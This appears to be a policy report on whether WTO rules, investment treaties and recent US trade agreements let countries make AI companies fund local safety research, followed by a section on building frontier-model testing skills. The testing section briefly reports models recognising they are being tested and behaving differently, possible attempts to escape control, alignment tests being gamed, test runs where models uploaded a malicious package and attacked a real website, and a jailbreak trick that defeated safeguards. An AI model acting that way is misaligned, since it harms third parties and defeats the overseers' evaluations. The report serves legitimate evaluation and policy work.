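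India's car rules show how much a government can do before it has to stop. From December 1997, a carmaker that wanted to import kits had to promise 50 per cent local content within three years of its first import and 70 per cent within five. A WTO panel reported in December 2001, and India withdrew its appeal in March 2002, according to the European Commission's *Measures affecting trade and investment in the motor vehicle sector*. By then, a company that had imported its first kits in early 1998 had passed the three-year deadline. WTO rulings normally require a state to change its rules but not to compensate anyone for past harm, so India lost little by the delay.

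Ontario and India both argued that they were only buying electricity for public purposes. The GATT exempts government purchases from national treatment, but the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, refused to apply the exemption because the governments were buying electricity while discriminating against foreign equipment, a different product. While its case was under way, India cut the required local share in its solar programme from 50 per cent in 2013 to 12.5 per cent, according to the CFR's *WTO Ruling Against India's Solar Policies Previews Clashes Between Trade and Climate*.

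India has since faced a similar complaint. In February 2026 the WTO set up a panel to examine Chinese claims against Indian incentives for batteries, cars and electric vehicles. Mongabay India's *China challenges India's domestic manufacturing incentives alleging unfair trade practices* (2025) reports a view that China's legal claims resemble those in the solar case. India evidently did not give up subsidies that favour domestic production after losing that case.

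The Brazilian case is the most relevant to research obligations. The rulings went mainly against the conditions in the Informatics Law and Inovar-Auto that favoured Brazilian goods, not against their research requirements. The Appellate Body also overturned some of the panel's subsidy findings, because a rule requiring a company to carry out a production step in Brazil does not necessarily force it to use Brazilian parts. No WTO member seems to have brought a case against the rewritten Informatics Law, which gives a credit for research spending. This suggests that research conditions attract fewer complaints than parts quotas, but does not prove that they are legal.

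Even a research condition can break the goods rules if it applies only to imports. Suppose a phone made in Jakarta can be sold freely, but an imported phone can be sold only if its maker pays for a training academy. The condition doesn't require local parts, but it still treats the imported phone worse. Indonesia's innovation route could face the same objection, although it was a concession to companies that did not want to use Indonesian parts.

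### Rules for services

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is more relevant to AI because it covers services that companies supply across borders as well as through local offices. But each government owes foreign suppliers national treatment only in the sectors it has agreed to open, and subject to any limits it has listed.

In almost all services, including those it has not listed, a government may not treat suppliers from one member country worse than those from another. A mandate that bound OpenAI but exempted DeepSeek because Beijing had offered a loan would be hard to defend under this rule.

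The WTO case closest to a ruling on local-research requirements concerned Canada's car import rules. To import vehicles duty-free, carmakers had to add a minimum amount of value in Canada. They could count parts and services towards it, including engineering and product development done in Canada. According to WTO (2011), the panel found that this treated foreign services and suppliers less favourably than Canadian ones. A carmaker had a reason to hire an engineer in Ontario even if one in Japan was better or cheaper.

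That finding would be a problem for a mandate that made AI companies buy testing from local laboratories. Foreign testing firms would lose the work because of where they were based. If the country imposing the mandate had opened testing services under GATS without reserving the right to discriminate, a foreign firm's government could cite the Canadian case against it. A country that had made no such commitment could impose the mandate.

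GATS also bars a government from capping foreign ownership or requiring a company to form a joint venture in sectors it has fully opened. The list of forbidden limits does not include research spending requirements, so a country that wants local involvement would be safer requiring such spending than requiring local ownership.

### Government purchases and defence

A government can often ask for more when it is the customer, because the national-treatment rules in GATT and GATS exempt purchases for its own use. A health ministry, for example, could make staff training a condition of buying a chatbot.

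The exemption is narrower for countries that have joined the WTO's Government Procurement Agreement. The agreement bans offsets in the purchases it covers. Its definition of offsets includes technology licensing, local investment and other conditions that encourage local development. Requiring a supplier to train evaluators as a condition of a contract would probably count as an offset. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore are parties, but India, Indonesia, Brazil, Vietnam and South Africa are not. The ban applies only to the agencies, services and contract sizes that each party has listed, and when they join, developing countries can negotiate a temporary right to use offsets.

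The agreement also lets parties exempt purchases of arms and other purchases that are indispensable for national security. South Korea could therefore ask Lockheed for fighter technology even though it had joined the agreement in the 1990s. A government buying a chatbot for its schools cannot assume that it may use the same contract terms.

GATT's security exception, Article XXI, lets a state take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, in cases such as arms trading, military supplies, and war or another emergency in international relations. GATS has a similar exception. In 2019 a panel hearing Ukraine's complaint against Russia decided that it could review whether a situation qualified for the exception. The United States argues that each state should decide for itself.

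An AI mandate might qualify if it covered models supplied to the armed forces. A training levy on an ordinary commercial chatbot would be much harder to defend as a response to an emergency in international relations. If the American view prevailed, any government could in theory call its AI rules a security measure. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, doubts that this would help weaker countries much, because only members with enough geopolitical weight could make the claim successfully. Naidu works for the South Centre, whose member countries have an interest in looser rules.

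### The complaints against China

Two complaints in 2018 came closer than any others to testing technology-transfer requirements against WTO rules. In one (DS542), the United States accused China of preventing foreign patent holders from enforcing their patents against joint ventures after their initial contracts had ended, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. suspends WTO dispute with China over IP practices* (2019). In June 2019 the United States asked the panel to suspend its work, and the panel never issued a ruling.

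The EU's complaint (DS549) went further. The WTO's *China* (2019) sets out its objections, including one to a law that made foreign partners bring "advanced" technology to a joint venture. Another rule required electric vehicle makers to show that they had mastered the relevant technology and, generally, to set up a design and development institution in China. The last requirement resembles a rule requiring an AI company to open a safety laboratory.

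The EU challenged these demands mainly under the protocol by which China joined the WTO in 2001, rather than under TRIMs. In that protocol, China promised not to make approval of investments depend on local content, offsets, technology transfer or research in China. Most members never made such a broad promise, so the EU's argument would not work against them. If the ordinary rules had clearly banned forced technology transfer, China would hardly have needed to make a separate promise. But countries that joined after the WTO began in 1995 negotiated their own terms, so Vietnam, for example, would need to check its commitments before copying a Chinese rule.

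China changed its law before either case reached a ruling. In March 2019 it removed several of the disputed provisions, and a foreign investment law that took effect in 2020 bars officials from forcing technology transfer. Zhou's *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* counts both cases as settled through changes to Chinese law and bilateral deals. The deals were the "Phase One" trade agreement with the United States in January 2020 and an investment agreement with the EU, which the two sides concluded in principle in December 2020 but never brought into force.

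It is hard to credit the WTO with much of this. The United States was also imposing tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars of Chinese goods, and China had its own reasons to attract investors. The complaints also did not end the argument, as the United States again raised concerns about Chinese technology transfer in April 2026, according to the National Law Review's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026).

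The EU's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act would itself impose similar conditions on investments above €100 million in strategic sectors by companies from countries with at least 40 per cent of world production. ORF America's *The EU's Green Industrial Policy Goes on the Defensive with Industrial Accelerator* explains that investors would have to meet at least four of six conditions. These include sharing know-how and spending at least 1 per cent of the EU business's gross revenue on research in the EU, according to Mayer Brown. *Selective Conditionality* (Jansen and Leichthammer, 2026) says that, in practice, the rules would mainly affect Chinese makers of electric vehicles and batteries.

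Naidu reports that China objected at the WTO in April 2026, mainly to the requirements for EU-made goods. The research and know-how conditions seem easier to defend legally. If the EU adopts them and nobody successfully challenges them, a country that wants similar conditions for AI data centres would have a useful political precedent.

### An AI model supplied over the internet

WTO goods rules would matter if a government required an AI company to use locally made servers in its data centre. The local-content rule for data centres in Selangor, Malaysia, is vulnerable under these rules, at least if developers have to meet it by buying local equipment. But a company that provides its model over the internet from servers abroad imports no physical goods. It is less certain whether goods rules cover open-weight models, because WTO members have never agreed whether a downloaded program is a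 good or a service.

If the model is a service, a panel must then decide which category of GATS commitments covers it. Governments made these commitments in the 1990s, long before today's AI models, in categories such as data processing and software services. Two rulings suggest that a panel would read the old categories broadly. In 2005 the Appellate Body decided that a US commitment on "other recreational services" covered online gambling, although the United States said it had never intended this (DS285). In 2009 it decided that a Chinese commitment on the distribution of sound recordings covered music sold over the internet (DS363). A country that fully opened its computer services would therefore be unwise to assume that its commitment excludes AI.

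Bangladesh promised little beyond telecoms and luxury hotels, so it has far more freedom than a country that opened its computer services to foreign suppliers.

The table applies these tests to some possible AI rules. The assessments are inferences from cases about other industries, because no panel has ruled on any AI mandate.

| Design | Rule most likely to cause trouble | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
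| Evaluators must get access to any model sold in the country | GATS, if officials apply the rule unfairly | Fairly safe if it covers domestic and foreign companies alike |
| All large AI providers pay into a safety research fund | GATS national treatment | Fairly safe, but weaker if only foreign companies are large enough to pay |
| Only foreign providers must train local evaluators | GATS national treatment | Unsafe if the country has opened the sector without limits; otherwise probably lawful |
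| Providers must buy tests from local laboratories | GATS national treatment, as in the Canadian car case | Unsafe if the country has opened testing services without limits |
| Foreign providers must form a joint venture | GATS market access | Unsafe if the country has opened the sector without limits |
| Government contracts require training | The procurement agreement's ban on offsets | Generally safe for non-parties; unsafe for parties in the purchases they have listed |
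| Data centres must use local servers | GATT and TRIMs | Unsafe almost everywhere |

The levy is the most interesting case because it looks neutral. Suppose a country charges 1 per cent of local revenue to every AI provider that earns more than $10 million there, and the only five that do are foreign. Their governments could argue that the rule favours small domestic chatbot makers in practice. The country could reply that a small local product is not similar to a frontier model, which carries different risks and needs different tests. This reply would be stronger if the threshold were based on a model's capability instead of revenue, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

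If the country lost that argument, it could still claim an exception. GATS allows measures that are necessary to protect public order or human life and health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. An evaluation before release would fit this exception much better than a training duty, since it checks the model that people will use. The country would have to explain why it could not protect people just as well by paying for its own evaluators.

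A recent ruling against the United States (DS623) shows what evidence a panel might want. American clean-energy projects earned a bonus tax credit if they used enough American steel, iron and components. The United States admitted that this broke WTO rules but said it was protecting public morals, meaning opposition to unfair competition. In January 2026 the panel rejected that defence because lawmakers and officials had talked about energy security, supply chains and manufacturing and had not made a moral case. It also noted that projects using foreign steel still received the ordinary credit, which fitted poorly with a moral objection to foreign steel.

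That case concerned the rules for goods, but a panel could reason the same way about AI. A minister who told voters that a training mandate would create technology jobs would weaken a later safety defence. So would a rule that let a company keep a dangerous model on the market as long as it paid for a university course. A government would do better to tie the training to a specific safety problem, such as testing safeguards in the local language, and to state that purpose when it proposes the law.

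### Enforcement without appeals

The tax-credit ruling has had little effect so far. Reuters' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026) reported that the panel wanted the United States to withdraw the bonus credits by October 1. Instead, the United States appealed in February. The Appellate Body has no members to hear the appeal because Washington has blocked new appointments for years, so the ruling cannot take effect. Naidu reports that appeals have stalled more than 30 panel rulings in the same way, and that developing countries, including Indonesia and India, made over half of those appeals.

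On November 24, 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies, and the United States refused for the 102nd time. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) describes the American complaint that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations members had never agreed to. Members are also discussing whether to make panel rulings final, which would remove the loophole.

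Some members have closed this gap among themselves by agreeing to settle appeals through arbitration. The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) lists participants including the EU, China, Japan, Britain, Australia, Brazil, Malaysia and Vietnam. It does not list the United States, India or Indonesia.

If the United States complained about a Malaysian mandate, Malaysia could appeal to the empty Appellate Body and keep the mandate. If China complained, Malaysia would have to accept arbitration. Malaysia is therefore more legally exposed to a complaint on behalf of DeepSeek than to one on behalf of OpenAI. India and Indonesia could block a ruling on a complaint from either country, though doing so might make it harder for them to complain about other countries.

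Even a binding ruling depends on the winner's ability to retaliate. The WTO can authorise a country to raise tariffs or suspend other trade benefits, but a small market that does this to a large one mostly hurts its own consumers. Large countries can also impose tariffs without going through the WTO. Brazil has complained to the WTO about two sets of American duties, of 25 per cent and 12.5 per cent, which Washington imposed after its own investigations into Brazilian policies. On November 24 the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel. Brazil can ask again and will almost certainly get one, but if it wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. For a small country that adopts an AI mandate, tariffs like these are probably a bigger risk than a WTO ruling.

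## Investment treaties and US trade agreements

Only governments can bring complaints at the WTO, but many investment treaties let a company claim damages directly from a state. In Mobil and Murphy v. Canada, two American oil companies won such a claim after a Canadian regulator required them to pay for research in Newfoundland. The case is the closest legal test so far of requiring AI companies to fund local safety research.

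### Newfoundland's research rule

A petroleum board regulates the oil fields off Newfoundland under a 1987 federal law and a matching provincial one. Before it can approve a new field, it must approve a "benefits plan" in which the company proposes research and training in the province. The plans for the two main fields, Hibernia and Terra Nova, contained principles but few firm commitments, according to ABLawg's *From Regulatory Chill to Regulatory Concussion*, a commentary from the University of Calgary's law faculty. As the fields moved into production, the board worried that research spending was falling.

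In November 2004 the board adopted guidelines, backdated to April, that set targets for research spending. It calculated the targets from the industry's average research spending, using figures from Statistics Canada. An operator that spent less than its target had to pay the difference into a research fund run by the board. To enforce the rule, the board wrote it into oil production permits.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a field earns C$1 billion in a year, the benchmark is 0.4 per cent of revenue, and the operator already spends C$1.5 million on research in the province. The target is C$4 million, so the operator must spend another C$2.5 million or pay that amount into the fund. Unlike Brazil's car programme, the rule had an outside benchmark and a penalty that the company could not avoid without giving up its oil.

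The operators challenged the guidelines in Newfoundland's courts and lost. Mobil and Murphy Oil, which held stakes in both fields, then filed a claim in 2007 under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which was in force between the United States, Canada and Mexico from 1994 to 2020. They asked for about C$66 million to cover costs expected to run until 2036.

### Research as a local service

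Article 1106 of NAFTA listed performance requirements that a government could not impose on investors, including buying or favouring local goods or services and transferring technology to anyone in the country. The list did not mention research spending. Canada argued that research and training were not "services", that the guidelines did not force anyone to buy locally, and that the companies could do the work themselves.

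The tribunal rejected all three arguments in May 2012, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Mobil Investments Inc. and Murphy Oil Corporation v. Government of Canada*. It treated research and training as ordinary service industries. It did not believe that a company could spend millions on them in the province without favouring local suppliers. It also held that in-house research counted as a service, because a service need not pass from one company to another. An AI mandate that let companies choose between their own laboratory, a university and a public fund would therefore face the same objection under such a treaty.

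Mobil and Murphy also argued that Canada had treated them unfairly by changing the rules after they had invested, but all three arbitrators rejected this claim. A government may change its rules, even at great expense to investors, unless the change is grossly unfair or breaks clear promises the government made to attract them. A country that promises an AI company stable rules in return for a data centre may find it harder to add a duty to train local people later.

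Canada had tried to protect its oil policy when it signed NAFTA by listing the 1987 law as an exception to Article 1106. The exception also covered later measures adopted under that law and consistent with it. Two of the arbitrators decided that the guidelines also had to be consistent with the benefits plans that the board had already approved. They found that the guidelines went too far beyond those plans, because the board based the targets on an industry average instead of each project's needs, substantially raised the required spending, and tightened its monitoring.

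Philippe Sands, the third arbitrator, agreed that the guidelines were a forbidden performance requirement but thought the exception covered them because they only had to be consistent with the law itself, a question Canadian courts had already settled. He warned that the majority's reading would lower the limit on regulation each time a regulator used its powers. ABLawg finds the dissent persuasive. A regulator that began with lenient rules would lose the right to make them stricter, which Canada can hardly have intended.

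Later tribunals do not have to follow the majority. But Canada lost its exception because its research obligation had an outside benchmark, required a real increase in spending and was closely monitored. A research obligation without these features is easy to evade. A government negotiating a treaty now would do better to name AI safety measures, including future and stricter ones, as an exception.

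### Damages for additional research

The majority refused to compensate the companies for future losses, because these depended on decades of oil prices, production levels and decisions by the board. It counted only actual losses, the difference between what the guidelines required and what the companies would have spent anyway. In February 2015 it awarded C$13.9 million to Mobil and C$3.4 million to Murphy, plus interest, for 2004 to 2012. Together this was about a quarter of their claim. Canada asked an Ontario court to set the award aside, lost, and paid in April 2016.

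Damages roughly equal the cost of the extra research a mandate causes. In the invented example, an operator that complied by doing C$2.5 million of extra research could claim that amount, but one that relabelled the same amount of ordinary engineering work would have lost nothing and could claim nothing. A state that loses such a case therefore pays for the extra research its mandate produced. Newfoundland could still benefit from the research, but Canadian taxpayers paid for much of what Mobil and Murphy owed. They could have funded it directly and avoided more than eight years of litigation.

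The board kept enforcing its guidelines after the ruling. The majority had described them as a continuing breach, so Mobil could bring another claim once it had more losses. It filed one in 2015, asking for C$19.9 million over spending from 2012 to 2015, according to the *Mobil v. Canada (II)* entry in the case database of UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body. The two sides settled before the tribunal decided whether Canada was liable.

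### Permission to operate and other advantages

Under Article 1106(4), a government could make an "advantage", such as a tax break, depend on training workers or doing research in the country. Newfoundland would not have breached the article by offering oil companies a tax credit for meeting the same targets. It breached the article by making the targets a condition of the permits the companies needed to keep producing oil.

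Brazil's data-centre regime, which requires research in return for tax relief, would be lawful under such a rule. A law that made a company fund a testing laboratory before it could open an office would probably be unlawful. Australia's expectations of data centres are a less clear case, but quicker attention from regulators looks more like an advantage than permission to operate. However, a mandate limited to advantages would have the same weakness as Brazil's regime, because it would bind only the companies that want those advantages.

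NAFTA also allowed some measures that were necessary to protect human life or health. This exception applied to the ban on favouring local services but not to the ban on compulsory technology transfer. A government might therefore have defended a rule requiring companies to fund safety research, if it could show that public funding would not work as well. It could not have used the exception to defend a rule requiring a company to hand over its testing tools.

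Article 1106 protected only investments in the host country. A company that sells a chatbot from servers abroad, with no local office or data centre, would have had no investment to protect.

### Treaties that repeat these rules

The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, still bans governments from making investors favour local services and still lets them tie advantages to research. But American companies can't use the new agreement to sue Canada over investments they make now. They can sue Mexico over performance requirements only if they hold government contracts in a few industries, such as oil and gas. The rule that Mobil relied on survives, but it is mostly up to governments to raise violations with each other.

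The CPTPP, a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Australia, Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam and Britain, also bans compulsory technology transfer and lets governments tie advantages to training or research. Its ban on requirements to buy locally covers only goods. The Newfoundland ruling depended on the word "services", so a company would find it harder to challenge a research-spending duty under the CPTPP. A duty to share its evaluation software would be easier to challenge.

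The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which links China with much of East and South-East Asia, bans compulsory technology transfer for most of its members but does not let companies sue governments that break the ban. The United States belongs to neither this agreement nor the CPTPP. An American AI company could still try to use the CPTPP if a British subsidiary with a substantial business in London owned its data centre in Vietnam.

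### The agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia

The United States has sought wider protection in the "reciprocal trade" agreements it negotiated after raising tariffs in 2025. It signed one with Malaysia in October 2025 and one with Indonesia in February 2026. Under Article 3.4, which is similar in both, neither country may require an American company to transfer or give access to a particular technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. The Malaysian text appears in the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

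This goes further than Article 1106 because it protects any American company doing business in the country, even one with no local investment, so it would cover a chatbot sold from Texas. But a duty to pay for a university course would not obviously breach it, since the company would not be giving anyone its technology. A duty to provide training in testing methods that researchers have already published would not obviously breach it either.

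Other clauses make a payment harder to impose. Malaysia agreed not to make American social media platforms and cloud providers pay into a domestic fund. It also promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". A levy on the largest AI providers might breach that promise if nearly all of them were American. Malaysia could defend the levy more easily if a Chinese company such as Alibaba also had to pay. A footnote recognises Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest but does not define its limits.

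In an annex to the US–Indonesia agreement, Indonesia agreed to exempt American companies and goods from local-content requirements. The clause is among the commitments on industrial goods, so it may not apply to AI services. It would exempt American phones from the rule that led Apple to pay for academies. If Indonesia kept the rule for Samsung and Xiaomi, it would treat South Korean and Chinese phones worse than American ones, which WTO rules generally forbid.

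The Malaysian agreement could also limit the country's alternatives if American companies refused to comply with a mandate. If Washington restricts a good or service from a third country on security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt an equivalent restriction or agree a timetable for one. A US ban on Chinese AI services could therefore extend to Malaysia, whose national AI programme uses a DeepSeek model. Malaysia could presumably keep running a model it had already downloaded, but it might lose access to later versions.

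### Transfer and inspection

Both agreements still allow a regulator or court to order a company to provide source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, for a specific investigation or inspection. The regulator or court must protect what it receives from unauthorised disclosure.

A technology transfer gives a recipient in Malaysia technology to use for its own purposes, which may include competing with the supplier, whereas an inspection lets officials check whether a company is obeying the law and requires them to keep its secrets. Inspection suits AI safety fairly well, because evaluators need to know whether a model is dangerous, not how to build a rival.

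The inspection exception has gaps for AI. Model weights are not source code in the usual sense, so a company could argue that Article 3.4 protects them as "proprietary knowledge" and that the exception does not cover them. It could make the same argument about testing an unreleased model, although a regulator that only sends the model questions and reads the answers would have a much better case. No tribunal has had to decide these questions, and a government would be wise to settle them in writing before signing.

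The exception also refers to a "specific" investigation or inspection, so a law that made every company deposit every new model with a national institute might not qualify. A law under which each major release led to an examination of that named model would be more likely to qualify. Only a regulatory body or judicial authority can use the exception, so a university laboratory, or an institute with no legal powers, might have to work on behalf of a regulator.

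Malaysia has more exceptions than Indonesia. It can require source code changes needed to comply with its laws, so it could plausibly order a company to fix safeguards that fail in Malay. It can also require access to software used in critical infrastructure, but only as needed to keep the infrastructure working. Both countries can ask for more when the government is the customer, because Article 3.4 does not apply to public purchases.

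The table applies both sets of rules to possible demands on AI companies. As with WTO law, the entries are inferences from rules that nobody has yet tested on AI.

| Demand | Rules like NAFTA's, for a company with local investments | Malaysian and Indonesian agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Spend a share of revenue on local research in order to operate | Unlawful if the ban covers local services | Not a transfer, but open to attack if nearly all the payers are American |
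| Do local research in return for a tax break | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| Give weights or private testing tools to a local institute | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Let a regulator examine the code of a named model | Probably lawful | Lawful, with safeguards against disclosure |
| Train officials as part of a government purchase | Usually exempt | Exempt from Article 3.4 |

Inspection does not teach anyone by itself, because the company has to open its software but does not have to explain it. The country needs inspectors who can already understand what they see. Malaysia might be able to hire enough of them, but a ministry with a dozen borrowed officials could not make much use of the power to inspect. Secrecy also limits how far knowledge spreads, since an inspector who moves to a university can take general skills but not the details of an unreleased model. Even so, a regulator that examines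 several models a year should learn from the work, and could hire an experienced foreign evaluator to supervise it.

### Agreements in limbo

Neither agreement seems to be in force yet. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Trump could not impose tariffs under the emergency-powers law he had used. Malaysia and Indonesia had made their promises in return for reductions in those tariffs, so both had reason to question what they still gained from the agreements. Malaysia's government called its agreement "null and void", then partly backed away from that statement. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) described the agreement as still unratified in June.

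Indonesia's agreement will take effect 90 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. In October, Antara News still called the agreement "proposed" (*Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal*, 2026). Either side could later end it with 30 days' notice, compared with 180 days under the agreement between Malaysia and the United States.

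The United States meanwhile found other legal grounds for tariffs. In March, the Office of the US Trade Representative opened Section 301 investigations into excess manufacturing capacity, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026). On July 24, the United States imposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 economies, citing forced labour, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026). Malaysia's rate was 10 per cent.

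On November 25, USTR proposed tariffs on 14 of the economies it had investigated for excess capacity, while its investigations into Mexico and Norway continued. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the rate for Malaysia and Indonesia at 18 per cent. The tariffs cannot take effect until after a public hearing on January 25, 2027.

Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reported that Malaysia's tariff rate could rise to 25 per cent if USTR is not satisfied with the country's commitments under the trade agreement. Washington may therefore penalise Malaysia over an agreement that may never come into force. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, also relied on the agreement, arguing that total tariffs should not exceed the 19 per cent that the two countries had agreed.

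### What retaliation could cost

Under NAFTA, Canada got a reasoned decision from a tribunal and paid only for losses the companies could prove. The Malaysian and Indonesian agreements create no tribunal. If the United States thinks either country has broken its promises, it can act under its own law, after consultations where practicable. The agreements also let the United States impose tariffs for other reasons, so giving up technology-transfer rules does not guarantee a country lower tariffs.

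The United States has already retaliated against technology-transfer practices. Its Section 301 case against China led to tariffs on $370 billion of imports, which were still in place when the law firm Kelley Drye published *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Regarding Excess Capacity in Manufacturing Sectors*. But China was a very large target, and the complaints against it covered far more than one rule. The November case against Indonesia concerned weak enforcement of labour laws, overproduction and "downstreaming", the policy of processing raw materials at home, according to Antara News' *Indonesia to pursue dialogue with US over proposed 18 percent tariff* (2026). Downstreaming resembles the local-content rule, since both try to build industry by limiting what companies may do abroad.

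A small AI mandate would probably not cause a trade dispute by itself, but it could add to US complaints about Indonesia while USTR is deciding between two tariff rates. Indonesia exported $31 billion of goods to the United States in 2025. One extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would be about $310 million a year, nearly twice the cash Apple pledged over several years. American importers would pay the duty at first, but they would push Indonesian suppliers to lower their prices.

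If Indonesian suppliers absorbed half the cost of an extra percentage point of tariff, they would lose $155 million a year. A mandate that secured a laboratory worth $5 million a year would then be a bad bargain if it raised the chance of that tariff increase by more than about 3 percentage points. Bangladesh faces the same proposed rate of 18 per cent, and its exporters depend heavily on American clothing buyers, so it would need to be very sure that the US government would not object to a mandate.

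## Learning to test frontier AI models

A country that risks tariffs to get help from AI companies should ask for help it cannot get elsewhere. Much of frontier model testing relies on published methods, free software and models that anyone can download. Only the companies can give access to unreleased models and internal records, but some experienced testers have already obtained a lot of this access without a mandate.

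### One evaluation from start to finish

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tested whether the model could do AI research by itself. That ability might speed up AI development so much that people could no longer supervise it.

To test this, METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them based on research work. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR also found that Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on a separate, more open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success.

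The 38 tasks were not hard enough to show the limits of Mythos 5's ability, so METR also drew on trends in earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

The table shows which parts of such an evaluation a team could do alone.

| Step | What a team can do alone | What needs the company's help |
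|---|---|---|
| Choose a risk | Read published risk assessments; ask local police, doctors or banks | Unpublished reports of misuse |
| Turn it into tasks | Adapt public tests; write new ones | Very little |
| Get the model | Download an open-weight model; use the public product | A version from before the release |
| Find its full ability | Practise prompting and further training on open-weight models | A version without safeguards |
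| Run and score the tasks | Use free software; time skilled people on the same tasks | A large usage allowance |
| Study how the model worked | Read its answers and actions | Its raw reasoning |
| Judge the risk | Use statistics and results from earlier models | Internal tests and monitoring records |
| Report | Publish methods and results | Permission to publish confidential evidence |

Most entries in the last column are forms of access, which a law can require. A team can practise the hardest skills, especially writing good tasks, on its own. Even METR, which has tested frontier models for years, ran short of hard tasks for Mythos 5.

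Interpreting a result is also harder than it looks. Suppose a team in Dhaka tests whether a chatbot will help write fraudulent messages in Bengali. It makes 300 attempts, and the safeguards hold every time. If the safeguards fail with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, which is 1 per cent for 300 attempts. The team can be fairly confident that the safeguards fail no more than 1 per cent of the time, but 100,000 similar requests could still produce 1,000 fraudulent messages. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attempts.

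The calculation also assumes that the team's requests resemble those of real fraudsters, which can't be checked with a formula. An experienced tester would find wordings that a beginner would never try, so a beginner's failure to find problems is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Practice without a company's permission

A new team can learn a lot by itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for free since May 2024. Open-weight models are good enough to practise on. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading frontier models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A team can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further, and so learn how much capability the safeguards were hiding.

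Governments have already published evaluations of this kind. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, reported on DeepSeek's models. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The same year, Singapore led an exercise in which government testers from Kenya and other countries checked two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili.

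A company could teach some things faster, but it has no complete testing method to hand over. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to pass them. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic has acknowledged that no single team can explore all the useful ways to test how models behave in difficult situations. A team in Nairobi might therefore contribute scenarios that a team in San Francisco would not think of.

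Where methods are unsettled, people probably learn best by working with someone experienced. Britain's institute hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Chinese carmakers also learned from workers who changed jobs. A poorer country might be able to hire one experienced supervisor for a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

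Testing frontier AI models partly takes ordinary statistical skill. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence. A good government statistician could have found most of the faults in the survey.

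A team cannot learn to judge a company's precautions by working with open-weight models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo, a London organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, does this kind of work for a living, so it has an interest in the argument. But the reasons are sound. A company's help matters most for the second, because outsiders cannot see its monitoring.

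A company also has fair reasons to keep beginners away from an unreleased model. Testers often run such models without their usual safeguards, so a badly built test can do real damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four incidents in which a test environment accidentally gave a model false information. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. All four incidents came from evaluations built by the same outside partner.

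Hackers also target testers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and used up a lot of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it has since spent more on security. A new institute would need good security before any company could sensibly trust it with an unreleased model, and it can build that security without the company's help.

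### Staff, money and legal powers

The best-known institutes started with very different resources. The figures below come from different years, and some cover more than testing.

| Body | Staff, money and computing power | Power over companies | How it gets unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of public computers worth £1.5 billion (2025) | None | Voluntary agreements |
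| CAISI, United States | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) | None | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | About 140 staff, most of whom do other work (2025) | Can demand access and impose fines | Law |
| India's AI Safety Institute | About $2.5 million over five years for all safety work (2024); 38,000 chips in a national scheme (2026) | None | No known arrangement |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Canadian and British aid grant; 13 staff at its partner centre (2025–26) | None | No known arrangement |

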